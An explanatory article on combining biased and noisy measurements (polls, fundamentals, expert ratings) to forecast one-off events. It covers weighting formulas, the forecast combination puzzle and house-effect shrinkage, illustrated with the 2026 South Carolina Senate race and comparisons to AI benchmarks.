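# Combining noisy measurements made for different purposes to forecast one-off events

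## What does it mean to forecast a one-off event from imperfect measurements?

A one-off event occurs once, or so rarely that nobody can estimate its frequency from its own past. Examples include a particular election and the first time an AI system reaches a stated level of ability. Forecasters who estimate the probability of such an event seldom have measurements designed for that purpose. They have polls, surveys, test scores, official records and expert opinion, which vary in quality and were often collected for other purposes. Economists, doctors and risk analysts face the same difficulty, but elections are the best-documented case because the polls are public and can be compared with an official count.

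The 2026 US Senate race in South Carolina is a typical example. Annie Andrews, a Democratic paediatrician who had never held elected office, ran against Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over the seat after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died in July. Five polls finished between October 26 and November 1. Andrews's share minus Graham's was −3, −2, 0, +1 and +5 points. Past results looked much worse for Andrews. Lindsey Graham had won the seat by about ten points in 2020, and according to Outlook India's *List Of Winners As Democrats Flip Senate, Dent Trump’s Grip* (2026), no Democrat had won a Senate election in the state since 1998. Professional raters, who grade each race from safe for one party to safe for the other, rated this one as leaning or tilting Republican. On November 3 Andrews won by 4.5 points. CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control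 of upper chamber* (2026) lists South Carolina among six states where the network projected that Democrats would take a Republican seat.

That is all the outcome data this race will ever produce. Nobody can rerun it to see how often Andrews wins.

### Instrument, target and event

A poll measures the voting intentions stated today by people who were reached and agreed to answer. The forecast's target quantity is the margin among the people who actually vote, perhaps months later. The event being forecast is that this margin exceeds zero.

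The gap between the poll and the target can be large. In late August, Abacus Data had Andrews one point ahead among 500 registered voters in South Carolina, but Graham 13 points ahead among 306 likely voters. Some of that difference is surely chance, because the samples are small. But the two figures also describe different populations, and only the likely voters are meant to resemble the November electorate.

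A second gap arises because the measurements are taken before the event. FiftyPlusOne, a site that aggregates US polls and forecasts congressional races, notes that the president's party has almost always lost ground between the summer and Election Day in a midterm year. Its model therefore adds 1.7 points to the opposition's national lead as of July 30. A five-point polling lead on that date becomes an expected win of 6.7 points, give or take about four points. The model would need this correction even if the July polls were flawless.

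AI benchmarks have the same structure. A benchmark uses a scoring rule to measure how many of a fixed set of tasks a system completes under test conditions. The event people care about may be that a system can do comparable work in real use, where instructions are vague and mistakes have consequences. An important difference is that an election result becomes known once officials count the votes, but there may never be an equivalent count for a capability in real use, and someone has to define the threshold for it.

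### Bias, noise and the cut-off

One equation covers polls, tests and ratings, once they are all on the same scale:

measurement *i* = target + bias *i* + noise *i*

or, in symbols, *yᵢ = θ + bᵢ + eᵢ*. Noise (*e*) is error that varies at random from one measurement to the next. Bias (*b*) is error that pushes a measurement in one direction and stays there when someone repeats it. The distinction matters because averaging treats the two differently. If *n* measurements have independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, the noise in their average has standard deviation *σ*/√*n*, so four times as many measurements halve it. The average bias does not shrink this way. It cancels only to the extent that different instruments err in opposite directions.

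The South Carolina polls show both parts. Their simple average had Andrews ahead by 0.2 points, 4.3 points short of the result. If each poll were a simple random sample, the average of five polls of these sizes would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from sampling noise. The miss was more than two and a half times that, which is hard to attribute to sampling noise alone. The polls may have reached too few of Andrews's supporters, or opinion may have moved toward Andrews at the end. Late movement also counts as bias in the equation, because the target is the Election Day margin and every poll taken before the movement misses it in the same direction.

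Before the count, nobody could have learned this from the polls alone. A true tie measured without bias and a 4.5-point Andrews lead measured with a bias of −4.3 would produce practically the same five numbers. To separate the target from the average bias, a forecaster needs information beyond the current measurements, usually a record of how accurate similar instruments were in the past. For example, FiftyPlusOne estimates from House and Senate polls since 1998 that polls paid for by campaigns and partisan groups overstate their own side by about two points. Without such a record, the forecaster can only guess the bias, and the forecast has to be wide enough to allow for it.

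The result of all this is a distribution for the target: a central estimate *m* and a standard deviation *s*. The event is the target passing a cut-off *c*, which in an election is a margin of zero. Its probability is the share of the distribution that lies beyond the cut-off. For a bell-shaped (normal) distribution,

P(event) = Φ((*m* − *c*)/*s*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Suppose a candidate has an expected margin of 2.5 points. If the standard deviation is also 2.5, the cut-off lies one standard deviation below the centre and the candidate has an 84% chance of winning. If the standard deviation is 5, the chance is 69%. The estimate of the margin is identical in both cases.

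| Expected margin | Chance of winning, standard deviation 2.5 | Chance of winning, standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| +2.5 points | 84% | 69% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −5 points | 2% | 16% |

As the bottom row shows, a forecaster who understates the uncertainty makes favourites look too safe and long shots look almost impossible. For rare or unprecedented events, the second mistake is often more serious.

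This is also why a candidate's share of the vote and chance of winning are such different numbers. In *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts*, Rakich (2026) distinguishes a polling average, which is a snapshot of opinion, from a forecast, and notes that a candidate at 51% in the polls may have a 75% chance of winning. In a two-way race, 51% means a two-point lead, and the formula gives a 75% chance of winning if the standard deviation is about three points.

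Several sources of uncertainty contribute to *s*, and if they are independent, their variances add. For example, suppose there are 1.6 points of leftover noise, 3 points of uncertainty about the bias that the polls share, and 3 points for opinion that may still move. The total is √(1.6² + 3² + 3²), or about 4.5 points. Even if extra polls removed the noise entirely, the total would fall only to 4.2, and a candidate expected to win by 2.5 points would go from a 71% chance to 72%. More measurements of the same kind help very little once noise is the smaller part of the error. With an AI capability, the cut-off itself may also be uncertain because people disagree about which test result amounts to the capability, and this adds another term to the sum.

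Many forecasters use simulation instead of the formula. FiftyPlusOne simulates the election 40,000 times, each time adding a different random error to its estimates, and a candidate's win probability is the share of simulations that the candidate wins. The logic is the same, but simulation is easier when hundreds of races share some of their errors and a forecaster wants the chance that a party wins a majority of them.

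### Four kinds of evidence

The most obvious evidence is a poll of the race in question, but often there isn't one. The vast majority of the 435 House districts never get a public poll, according to FiftyPlusOne. Some firms' polls are also consistently one to four points more favorable to one party than other firms' polls. And campaigns can choose whether to release the polls they pay for, so the published ones may be unrepresentative.

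When forecasters have no direct measurement, they use a proxy, a measurement of something related. For a district without polls, the FiftyPlusOne model starts from national polls on which party people want in Congress and from how the district voted for president relative to the country. It then uses polls from other districts to estimate what a local poll would probably find. This makes the error much wider, with a range of about nine points of margin for an unpolled House seat. Using a proxy also assumes that the link between the two quantities holds in the case at hand. Most AI benchmark scores are proxies, even when they look like direct measurements.

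Structural predictors, which election forecasters call the fundamentals, are even less direct measurements. They include past results, incumbency and fundraising, which can be known without asking anyone how they will vote. Campaigns report their finances because disclosure law requires it, and forecasters reuse the records. South Carolina's voting history favoured Graham, but fundraising favoured Andrews, who had raised about $24 million by mid-October against Graham's $1.9 million.

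A structural predictor can fail because the relationship behind it changes. Incumbents still do better than their district's partisanship would suggest, but by less than they used to, so FiftyPlusOne lets the weight of each predictor drift from one election to the next. A predictor can also fail because a category fits the case badly. Darline Graham was technically the incumbent, but she had held the seat for only a few months and had not won it in a general election. The FiftyPlusOne model gives first-term members half the usual credit for incumbency and gives no experience points for an office the candidate was appointed to. These rules are sensible, but the modelers had to choose them by judgement before they could apply any data to this race.

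Expert judgement can include information that the other three miss. Race raters talk to candidates and campaign staff and see private polls. But they give labels, so a forecaster has to convert "lean Republican" into an expected margin using past results in seats with that label. Raters also read the same public polls as everyone else, so their ratings partly repeat evidence already in the forecast. In midterm years, they have also been slow to move competitive seats towards the party out of power.

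The weight each of these should get depends on how large its errors are and how much they overlap with the errors of the others.

### What a probability means when there is only one case

Suppose a forecaster had given Andrews a 40% chance of winning. This can be read as a frequency, meaning that candidates in her position win four out of ten races like this one. It can instead be read as a degree of belief, or credence, meaning how strongly the forecaster expects her to win, and therefore the odds at which the forecaster would take either side of a bet.

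Simulations can blur the distinction between a frequency and a degree of belief. When a candidate wins 16,000 of 40,000 simulated elections, 40% is a frequency among imaginary elections that the modeller generated from assumptions about *m* and *s*. It therefore expresses the modeller's beliefs, and how good those beliefs are depends on how well the assumptions match real elections.

The frequency reading requires a group of "races like this one", but every race belongs to many groups. Democrats won none of the South Carolina Senate elections after 1998 and before 2026, while one would expect about half of all candidates whose final polls showed roughly a tie to win. The probability therefore depends on which group someone chooses, and the race itself does not determine the right one. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

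Rating records compiled by FiftyPlusOne show how much a forecast can depend on which past seats are used for comparison. Over the last five midterms, seats still rated as toss-ups 180 days before the election finished, on average, about five points in favour of the party out of power. Seats that the Cook Political Report, one of the main raters, had leaning against that party at the same stage finished an average of only 0.3 points in its favour. A seat that Cook rates as leaning against the out-party and another rater calls a toss-up belongs to both groups. Assuming a standard deviation of five points, the out-party's chance of winning that seat is 84% based on the toss-up group and 52% based on the Cook group.

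Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem remains when probabilities are read as credences. A theory that requires only consistent beliefs avoids the problem but gives no guidance, since a forecaster could consistently have given Andrews 5% or 95%. A theory of which beliefs are reasonable given the evidence has to specify which facts about the case count, which brings the problem back. Hájek proposes treating probability as conditional from the start, so that a forecaster always gives the chance of a win given certain facts, never an unconditional chance. He accepts that this leaves the practical question of which facts to use. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that renaming probabilities as credences solves nothing and that the real issue is which objective considerations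 should constrain them.

A narrow reference class resembles the case more closely but contains few outcomes, sometimes none, while a broad one contains many outcomes from cases that may differ in ways that matter. The 2026 Senate race in Kansas shows the danger of relying on one class. No Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1932, so a forecast based only on the state's history would have put the chance near zero. The final polling averages were a much better guide. They had the Democrat, Adam Hamilton, ahead by between 3.4 and 5 points, and he won by 5.4. In South Carolina on the same night, the polls were also a better guide than the state's history, but they were still off by more than four points.

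Choosing a reference class is easier when forecasting many cases at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem when someone estimates many individual probabilities together, though they cannot solve it for any single one. Congressional forecasters are in roughly that position, with 470 races in 2026 and thousands of earlier ones they can use to test which groupings would have predicted the results. Someone forecasting the first AI system to cross a given capability threshold has far fewer comparable cases, so the forecast depends more on the choice of class.

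## How much should each measurement count?

The simple average of the final South Carolina polls gave each of the five polls a weight of one-fifth. Some of those polls were presumably better than others. A weighted average can allow for that by giving better measurements larger weights, with all the weights still adding up to one, but it is hard to decide how much larger those weights should be.

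### Independent measurements without bias

Take two measurements of the same margin. Both are unbiased, and their noise is independent, with standard deviations *s₁* and *s₂*. The first gets a weight of *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*. The combination is unbiased whatever *w* is, so the only thing left to improve is its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

variance = *w*²*s₁*² + (1 − *w*)²*s₂*²

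This is smallest where its slope, 2*ws₁*² − 2(1 − *w*)*s₂*², equals zero. Solving for *w* gives

*w* = *s₂*² / (*s₁*² + *s₂*²)

which is the same as making each weight proportional to 1/*s*². Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting, and it works for any number of independent measurements. The variance of the result is one divided by the sum of all the 1/*s*² terms.

Suppose the standard deviations are 2 and 4 points. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the combination has a standard deviation of 1.79. Adding a measurement with twice the noise therefore still improves on using the better one alone, as long as the noisier one gets a small enough weight. With equal weights the standard deviation is 2.24, which is worse than using the first measurement alone.

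A poll's sampling variance is inversely proportional to its number of respondents, so inverse-variance weights are proportional to sample size. This treats all the interviews as one big poll, which is correct only if sampling is the sole source of error.

### A large biased sample against a small sound one

Bias adds to a measurement's error without adding to its noise. The expected squared error of a measurement is its squared bias plus its variance, *b*² + *s*². If only the first measurement is biased, the algebra above still holds, with *b₁*² + *s₁*² in place of *s₁*².

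In a close two-way race, the sampling error of a poll's margin has a standard deviation of about 100/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of respondents. That is 1 point for an online survey of 10,000 people and 5 points for a random sample of 400. If anyone could join the online survey, and such surveys are typically biased by about 6 points in an unpredictable direction, its expected squared error is 6² + 1² = 37, compared with 25 for the random sample.

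Weighting by sample size would give the large survey 96% of the weight, and the combined estimate would typically miss by 5.9 points, which is worse than using the small sample alone. Weighting by the inverse of total squared error would give the large survey 40% of the weight and reduce the typical miss to 3.9 points.

If the forecaster knew the direction and size of the bias, they should subtract it, as FiftyPlusOne does with the two-point bias of partisan polls toward their own side. The large survey would then regain most of its weight. A forecaster should reduce a measurement's weight for the bias they expect to remain after any correction.

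Forecasters often don't need to estimate bias and noise separately, because a source's past errors contain both. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of rules that weight each source by the inverse of its average squared past error. One version raises that average to a power *k* before inverting it. Setting *k* to 0 gives equal weights, 1 gives ordinary inverse weighting, and larger values concentrate the weight on the sources with the smallest errors. Other versions count only the most recent errors, or count older ones less. These adapt faster when a source changes, but they estimate the weights from less data.

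### When two sources make the same mistakes

All of this assumed that the errors of the two measurements were independent. Polls that miss the same voters, or analysts who read the same polls, make correlated errors. If *r* is the correlation between the two errors (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they always move together in proportion), the variance of the combination gains a third term:

variance = *w*²*s₁*² + (1 − *w*)²*s₂*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rs₁s₂*

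Setting the slope to zero again gives the weight associated with Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, the article that founded this literature:

*w₁* = (*s₂*² − *rs₁s₂*) / (*s₁*² + *s₂*² − 2*rs₁s₂*)

Here is what it gives for the same two sources as before, with standard deviations of 2 and 4:

| Correlation of errors | Weight on better source | Weight on worse source | Error with these weights | Error with equal weights |
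|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.65 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.79 | 2.86 |

The negative weight is correct. At a correlation of 0.8, whenever the better source is one point too high, the worse source is on average 1.6 points too high. So if the better source has a candidate ahead by 3 points and the worse source has the same candidate ahead by 6, both are probably too high, and we can estimate by how much from the gap between them. The formula gives 1.33 × 3 − 0.33 × 6, or a lead of 2 points, which is lower than either reading.

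At a correlation of 0.5, when the better source is off by some amount, the worse source is off by the same amount on average. The gap between them then doesn't help predict the better source's error, so the worse source gets no weight. Wallis (2011) notes in *Combining Forecasts* that this is the only case in which combining cannot help. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues state in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger one, which here is 2/4.

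Negative weights are risky when the correlation is a guess. If a forecaster assumes a correlation of 0.8 and uses weights of 1.33 and −0.33, but the errors are actually independent, the combined estimate has an error of 2.98 points, compared with 1.79 for the best weights. Assuming independence when the correlation is really 0.8 gives a smaller error of 2.29. Two papers from 1992 that Wang and colleagues review found that forbidding negative weights did at least as well as a simple average and better than unrestricted regression weights.

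### The limit on what an average can achieve

With many sources of similar quality, the weights matter less than the error they have in common. Write each measurement's error as a shared part, identical for all of them, plus an independent part. Averaging *n* measurements shrinks only the independent part:

variance of the average = *s*²(shared) + *s*²(independent)/*n*

The table uses a shared standard deviation of 2.5 points and an independent one of 3.5.

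| Number of measurements | Error of their average | Independent measurements that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Ten measurements remove most of the error that averaging can remove, and the next ninety reduce it by only about another 0.2 points. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) provides the result behind the last column. It showed that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the ceiling on this equivalent number tends to be "remarkably low". For *n* sources whose errors all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, the equivalent number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. In the table, the shared part makes up 34% of each measurement's variance, so *ρ* is 0.34 and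 the ceiling is about three.

Real experts' estimates can be much more correlated than that. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell, using the same five pieces of information. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the thirteen equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. Broomell and Budescu also list correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. At a correlation of 0.8, no number of experts is equivalent to more than 1.25 independent forecasters. These conversions are rough because the formula requires the correlation of experts' errors, and their estimates can also agree because they are right.

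A different kind of evidence can therefore improve a forecast far more than its accuracy suggests. The ten measurements in the table have a combined error of 2.7 points. Suppose a forecaster adds one that is as inaccurate as any of them (4.3 points) but shares none of their error. The right weight for the new measurement is 29%, which reduces the combined error to 2.3. That is a bigger improvement than ninety more measurements of the old kind would bring. If the forecaster instead averages all eleven equally, the new measurement gets 9% of the weight, the error falls only to 2.5, and about half of the improvement is lost. Broomell and Budescu report a similar result for expert panels, where adding someone whose judgements differ can help more than adding the most accurate person available.

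Shared information causes a related problem even when everyone uses it well. Wallis considers forecasters who each combine one public signal with a private signal. Averaging their forecasts reduces the weight on each private signal but not on the public one, so the average relies too heavily on the public signal. With ten forecasters and a standard deviation of 3 points for every signal, his formulas give the average forecast an error of 1.6 points. Someone who could see all eleven signals and weight them properly would have an error of 0.9 points. Wallis cites a study of growth forecasts for 38 countries in which correcting the average for this problem would have cut its error by about 5% in 2007 and 2008. The gain is much smaller than in the example, perhaps because nobody can observe the private signals separately.

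Changing the weights can do little to correct an error that the polls share. In South Carolina, a forecaster could have matched Andrews's actual margin only by giving about 92% of the weight to the most favourable poll and splitting the rest among the other four, and nothing known before the election could have justified that.

### Why equal weights are so hard to beat

Bates–Granger weights often do worse in practice than equal weights, even though they are constructed to do at least as well. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after finding that simple averages kept beating more elaborate schemes.

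Wang and colleagues report that a simple equal-weight combination came third for yearly series in the M4 competition, which compared forecasting methods on a large collection of data series. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues tried a range of weighting methods on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

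The usual explanation is that the formula needs the true variances and correlations, which forecasters have to estimate from past errors. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) pointed out that the weights are optimal only if those quantities are known. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, used simulations and a reanalysis of Stock and Watson's data to argue that errors in the estimated weights account for the puzzle.

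With two sources, using a weight *w* instead of the ideal weight *w*\* raises the variance of the combination by (*w* − *w*\*)² × *D*, where *D* is the variance of the difference between the two measurements. Equal weights therefore add (½ − *w*\*)² × *D*. A weight estimated from separate past data, and right on average, adds the variance of that estimate times *D*. Both increases are proportional to *D*, so estimating the weight is better than using equal weights only if the estimate's typical error is smaller than the distance between the ideal weight and one-half.

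Suppose the forecaster fits the weight by regression on past outcomes, and the errors are normal and behave the same way over time. If two sources have standard deviations of 3 and 3.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the ideal weight on the better one is 0.65, and the forecaster needs about 33 past cases before the fitted weight is expected to beat a simple average. If the sources are independent and have standard deviations of 2 and 4, the ideal weight is 0.8, and the forecaster needs only about four. Weights are hardest to learn when the sources are similar in quality, which is also when learning them improves the forecast least.

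Claeskens and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation. They generated series in which each value depends on the previous two, then made two forecasts of the next value, one from the latest value and one from the value before it. They estimated the weight for combining the forecasts from 30 past observations, and repeated this a million times for each setting. The forecasts used the true parameters, so all the added error came from estimating the weights. The table shows how the error variance changed, compared with equal weights, in four of their settings.

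| Average fitted weight on first forecast | Fitted weights, correlation included | Fitted weights, correlation ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (ideal weight 0.50) | 3.5% worse | 0.2% worse |
| 0.34 | 2.9% worse | 0.2% better |
| 0.23 | 5.6% better | 5.5% better |
| 0.19 | 15.6% better | 14.3% better |

The last column, which leaves out the correlation, is the most useful one for a forecaster. This approach requires estimating one fewer quantity, and in these settings it avoided nearly all of the losses while keeping nearly all of the gains. Smith and Wallis likewise advised that anyone who insists on estimating weights should base them on each source's squared error and ignore correlations between errors. A forecaster can leave correlations out when choosing weights among similar sources, but still has to include them when working out how uncertain the combination is.

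Forecasters of one-off events also rarely have as many as thirty observations. With one national election every two years, collecting that many would take sixty years, and the instruments are unlikely to stay the same for that long. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists such structural breaks among the causes of the puzzle, alongside estimation error. A polling firm that switches from telephone calls to online panels is in effect a new instrument, so its past errors may not predict its future ones well.

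*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes the estimation-error account. It argues that, in large samples, errors in the weights add almost nothing to the variability of the usual tests of accuracy. Most of the variability comes from the underlying forecasting models, which makes it hard to distinguish estimated weights from equal ones with these tests. Wang and colleagues present this line of work as opposed to that of Claeskens and colleagues, but the two are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because estimating weights adds less error as past cases accumulate. Claeskens and colleagues' small-sample result is the relevant one for a forecaster with ten past outcomes.

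### When unequal weights pay, and how far to go

Equal weights are exactly right when all the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, and nearly right when the differences are small. They can make the forecast noticeably worse when one source is far less accurate than the rest, as the table for standard deviations of 2 and 4 showed, or when ten of eleven sources are near-copies of one another. In the second case, it makes sense to average within each group of similar sources first and then weight the groups. Wang and colleagues describe a method that sorts forecasts into clusters by past performance, averages each cluster, and then estimates weights.

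Forecasters can set some unequal weights without learning them from outcomes. They know before any election that a sample of 2,000 has less sampling error than a sample of 200. Using that fact adds no estimation error, but the larger poll should get less than ten times the weight because of shared error and bias. If each poll also has 3 points of independent error from other sources, the ratio of the ideal weights falls from 10 to about 4.

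Between these extremes, forecasters can shrink the estimated weights towards equality:

weight used = *λ* × equal weight + (1 − *λ*) × estimated weight

A *λ* of 1 gives a simple average, and a *λ* of 0 uses the weights estimated from the data unchanged. For two sources, the best *λ* is *V* / (*V* + *d*²), where *V* is the variance of the estimated weight and *d* is the distance between the ideal weight and one-half. The best *λ* is therefore large when there are few past cases or the sources are alike. With ten past cases, the two examples above give the following results.

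| Sources | Best *λ* | Error, equal weights | Error, fitted weights | Error, shrunk weights | Error, ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3.5, correlation 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.82 | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.77 |
| 2 and 4, independent | 0.18 | 2.24 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 1.79 |

Shrinkage matches or slightly beats the better of the two simpler methods in both rows. Its main value is protection against choosing the wrong one. These results slightly overstate its performance, because the best *λ* depends on the ideal weight, which the forecaster doesn't know.

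One way to choose *λ* is to hold back some past cases and see which value works best on them. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) does this, estimating the weights in one period and the amount of shrinkage in a second, from July 2000 (or July 1999) to December 2006. Its own method had an advantage at short horizons, but no shrinkage method dominated at longer ones. This comparison used the same data that had tuned the methods. Few people forecasting one-off events have enough past outcomes to divide them this way.

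*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) leaves the average's weights alone and corrects the result for errors that tend to persist from one period to the next. On a US survey of professional economic forecasters, a correction coefficient of about 0.5 often improved accuracy noticeably, and the same correction made estimated optimal weights competitive again. The correction requires a series of outcomes close enough together that the last error helps predict the next. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) covers outcomes that arrive late and are then revised, and discusses methods that multiply each source's weight by a factor based on its latest error. These weights can't become negative, and if they start equal, a few outcomes usually change them only a little.

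When past cases are scarce, Wang and colleagues recommend a simple average or weights that ignore correlations, with trimming to limit the effect of extreme values. They also describe a Bayesian alternative that treats the forecaster's prior beliefs about the sources' errors as equivalent to a certain number of earlier observations. If that number is 20, the prior supplies two-thirds of the information behind the weights when there are 10 real observations, and all of it when the event has no precedent.

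## How do election forecasters turn polls into a probability?

FiftyPlusOne launched its forecast of the 470 House and Senate races on August 3, 2026, and published a detailed account of its method. Its modellers make three estimates of the margin in every race, one from polls, one from fundamentals and one from expert ratings, and blend them. Then they estimate how wrong the blend is likely to be and simulate the election with errors of that size.

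Silver Bulletin, forecaster Nate Silver's site, follows the same general plan with a model whose oldest code dates from 2010. The two teams used much the same public data but made different choices at almost every step, so comparing them shows where the method depends on judgement.

### Making polls comparable

FiftyPlusOne uses nearly every public poll. It leaves out polls of match-ups that won't happen, "synthetic" polls with AI-generated answers, and state or district figures derived from a national survey with a statistical model. An average needs measurements with independent errors, and the last two kinds are closer to other people's forecasts. When a poll reports results for several populations, FiftyPlusOne uses the one for likely voters, so it would count the Abacus Data poll of South Carolina as a 13-point lead for Graham and ignore the one-point Andrews lead among registered voters.

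A poll's weight in the average falls as it ages, by about 3% a day early in the campaign and 14% a day in the final two weeks. A poll therefore loses half its weight in 23 days at the early rate and in less than five at the later one. Polls leave the average after 90 days, which is why a forecast sometimes moves on a day with no news.

Old polls also need correcting, because opinion may have moved since the interviews. FiftyPlusOne measures the movement with the generic ballot, the national poll question about which party people want in Congress. If Democrats have gained two points on that question since a poll was taken, it adds two points to the Democrat in that poll and subtracts two from the Republican. Silver Bulletin applies only a fraction of the national change because partial corrections worked better on past elections. That makes sense if some of the national change is noise and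 some doesn't occur in the race being forecast.

The next correction adjusts every poll to reflect likely voters. FiftyPlusOne estimates how far polls of registered voters and of all adults typically differ from polls of likely voters in the current campaign, then adjusts that estimate towards the historical gap. The correction usually helps Republicans, but in 2026 Democrats were doing one to two points better among likely voters. Silver Bulletin replaced its old assumption that the correction favours Republicans with a neutral one. In early August, its correction raised the Democrats' national lead from about 6.5 points to about 8.

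A further adjustment accounts for the interview method, because telephone polls as a group can differ from online polls. This adjustment averages less than one point.

Forecasters apply a larger correction to polls paid for by campaigns or partisan groups. FiftyPlusOne shifts them by the two points mentioned earlier, up from one point in its July estimates, and gives them about half the normal weight. Silver Bulletin puts the average bias at about four points. The two sites may disagree less than these numbers suggest, because moving two points of support from one candidate to the other changes the margin by four.

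In this invented example, a Democratic campaign paid for a poll of registered voters, who were interviewed three weeks ago, and the Democrat led by six points. The table adds up the corrections, each expressed as a change in the margin. The last row uses the house-effect rule explained below.

| Step | Democratic margin afterwards |
|---|---|
| Published result | +6 |
| Democratic sponsor: subtract 2 | +4 |
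| Registered to likely voters: add 1.5 | +5.5 |
| National movement since the poll: add 1 | +6.5 |
| Firm leans Democratic by 3 points in five polls: subtract half of that | +5 |

A poll that loses 3% of its weight each day keeps 53% after three weeks, and the sponsor rule halves that to 26%. The modeller has to correct for the sponsor before measuring the firm's lean. Otherwise, if a firm works mainly for Democratic campaigns, the same bias would be subtracted twice from its polls.

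Each correction is an estimate with its own error. If the four corrections have independent errors of about one point each, they raise the standard deviation of a 500-person poll only from 4.5 points to 4.9. But every poll of registered voters gets the same likely-voter correction, so averaging more of these polls doesn't remove any error in it.

### House effects

A polling average can move without any voter changing their mind, because the mix of firms publishing polls changes from week to week. Suppose a race is exactly tied, and one firm's polls always overstate the Democratic margin by three points while another's always overstate the Republican margin by three. If the first firm publishes three polls one week and the second publishes one, the average shows a Democratic lead of 1.5 points. If the second firm publishes three the next week and the first publishes one, the average shows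 a Republican lead of 1.5 points, a swing of three points. Strength In Numbers' *How to rig a polling average* calls these movements "phantom swings" and describes how extra polls from firms favourable to Donald Trump inflated some averages of his approval rating.

To prevent this, FiftyPlusOne first computes a provisional average for every race. It then measures how far each firm's polls sit from those averages across all the races the firm has polled in the campaign. A lean measured from a handful of polls could easily be chance, so the modellers keep only part of it:

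share of lean kept = *n*/(*n* + 5)

where *n* is the firm's number of polls. A firm may also lean differently in one particular race than it does elsewhere. The modellers add back *n*/(*n* + 20) of that difference, with *n* now counting only the firm's polls of that race.

| Number of polls | Share kept of the lean across the campaign | Share kept of the difference in one race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 9% |
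| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 50 | 91% | 71% |

Suppose a firm's 50 polls lean Democratic by three points on average, but the five that cover one Senate race lean Democratic by six. The modellers keep 91% of the three-point average lean, or 2.7 points, and 20% of the extra three points in that race, or 0.6. They then subtract 3.3 points from the firm's polls of that race.

This is the standard form for shrinkage. If firms' true leans vary around zero with standard deviation *τ*, and single polls vary around their firm's true lean with standard deviation *σ*, the best estimate of a firm's lean is its measured lean multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²), where *n* is the number of polls. With *σ* at 4.5 points, a constant *σ*²/*τ*² of 5 is right if true leans have a standard deviation of about two points, and a constant of 20 is right if the race-specific differences have a standard deviation of about one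 point. Using the larger constant for those differences therefore means assuming that a firm that leans three points one way leans about that much in most races.

A polling firm's record from all earlier campaigns makes up at most about a fifth of the estimate in House races and a tenth in Senate races. Each older cycle gets half the weight of the one after it.

This procedure compares firms with one another, so it can't detect an error that they all share. It also pulls the average toward whichever firm publishes the most polls. If the Democratic-leaning firm in the example had published three-quarters of the polls all year, the provisional average would have been +1.5, and fully removing the measured leans would have moved both firms' polls to +1.5. FiftyPlusOne partly counters this by dividing each poll's weight by the square root of the number of polls the firm has recently taken in that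 race, so four polls from one firm count as two. It has no similar correction for shared error, and Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polls understated the Democratic margin by about four points on average across 27 statewide races.

A forecaster could instead compare each firm's past polls with actual results. One version of the model in *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (Branstetter, Chian and colleagues, 2024) does this by shifting each firm's polls by its average lean in past elections. This can correct a bias that all firms share, but only if the bias persists. In the paper's data, state polls leaned Republican in 2008 and 2012 and then Democratic over the following decade, so a correction learned from the first two elections would have made the later polls less accurate.

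Decision Desk HQ, another US election site, does not adjust for house effects and argues that "keeping it simple pays dividends". This is the same lesson as the forecast combination puzzle, but it applies less strongly to house effects because a modeller can estimate pollsters' leans from all the polls in the current campaign, while weights based on accuracy require past outcomes, of which there are few.

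### Seats without polls

For a House district with no polls, FiftyPlusOne starts from the district's partisan lean, meaning how much more Democratic or Republican it votes for president than the country does. The latest presidential election gets 80% of the weight and the one before it gets 20%.

A district that was four points more Republican than the country in the latest election and nine points more Republican in the previous one has a lean of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9, or five points Republican. If Democrats lead the generic ballot by six points, the starting point for the district is a Democratic lead of one. The modellers then fit a regression to the districts that have polls to estimate, among other things, how incumbents are doing compared with their starting points. If Republican incumbents are running two points ahead and this district has a Republican incumbent, the estimate becomes a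 Republican lead of one.

When a seat has polls, they pull the estimate towards their average. The estimate can differ from that average by about two points with a single poll, but by only a third of a point with about five. These limits are little guide to how accurately the polls reflect voters. Sampling error alone is 4.5 points for a single poll of 500 people, so the modellers have to add most of the uncertainty later.

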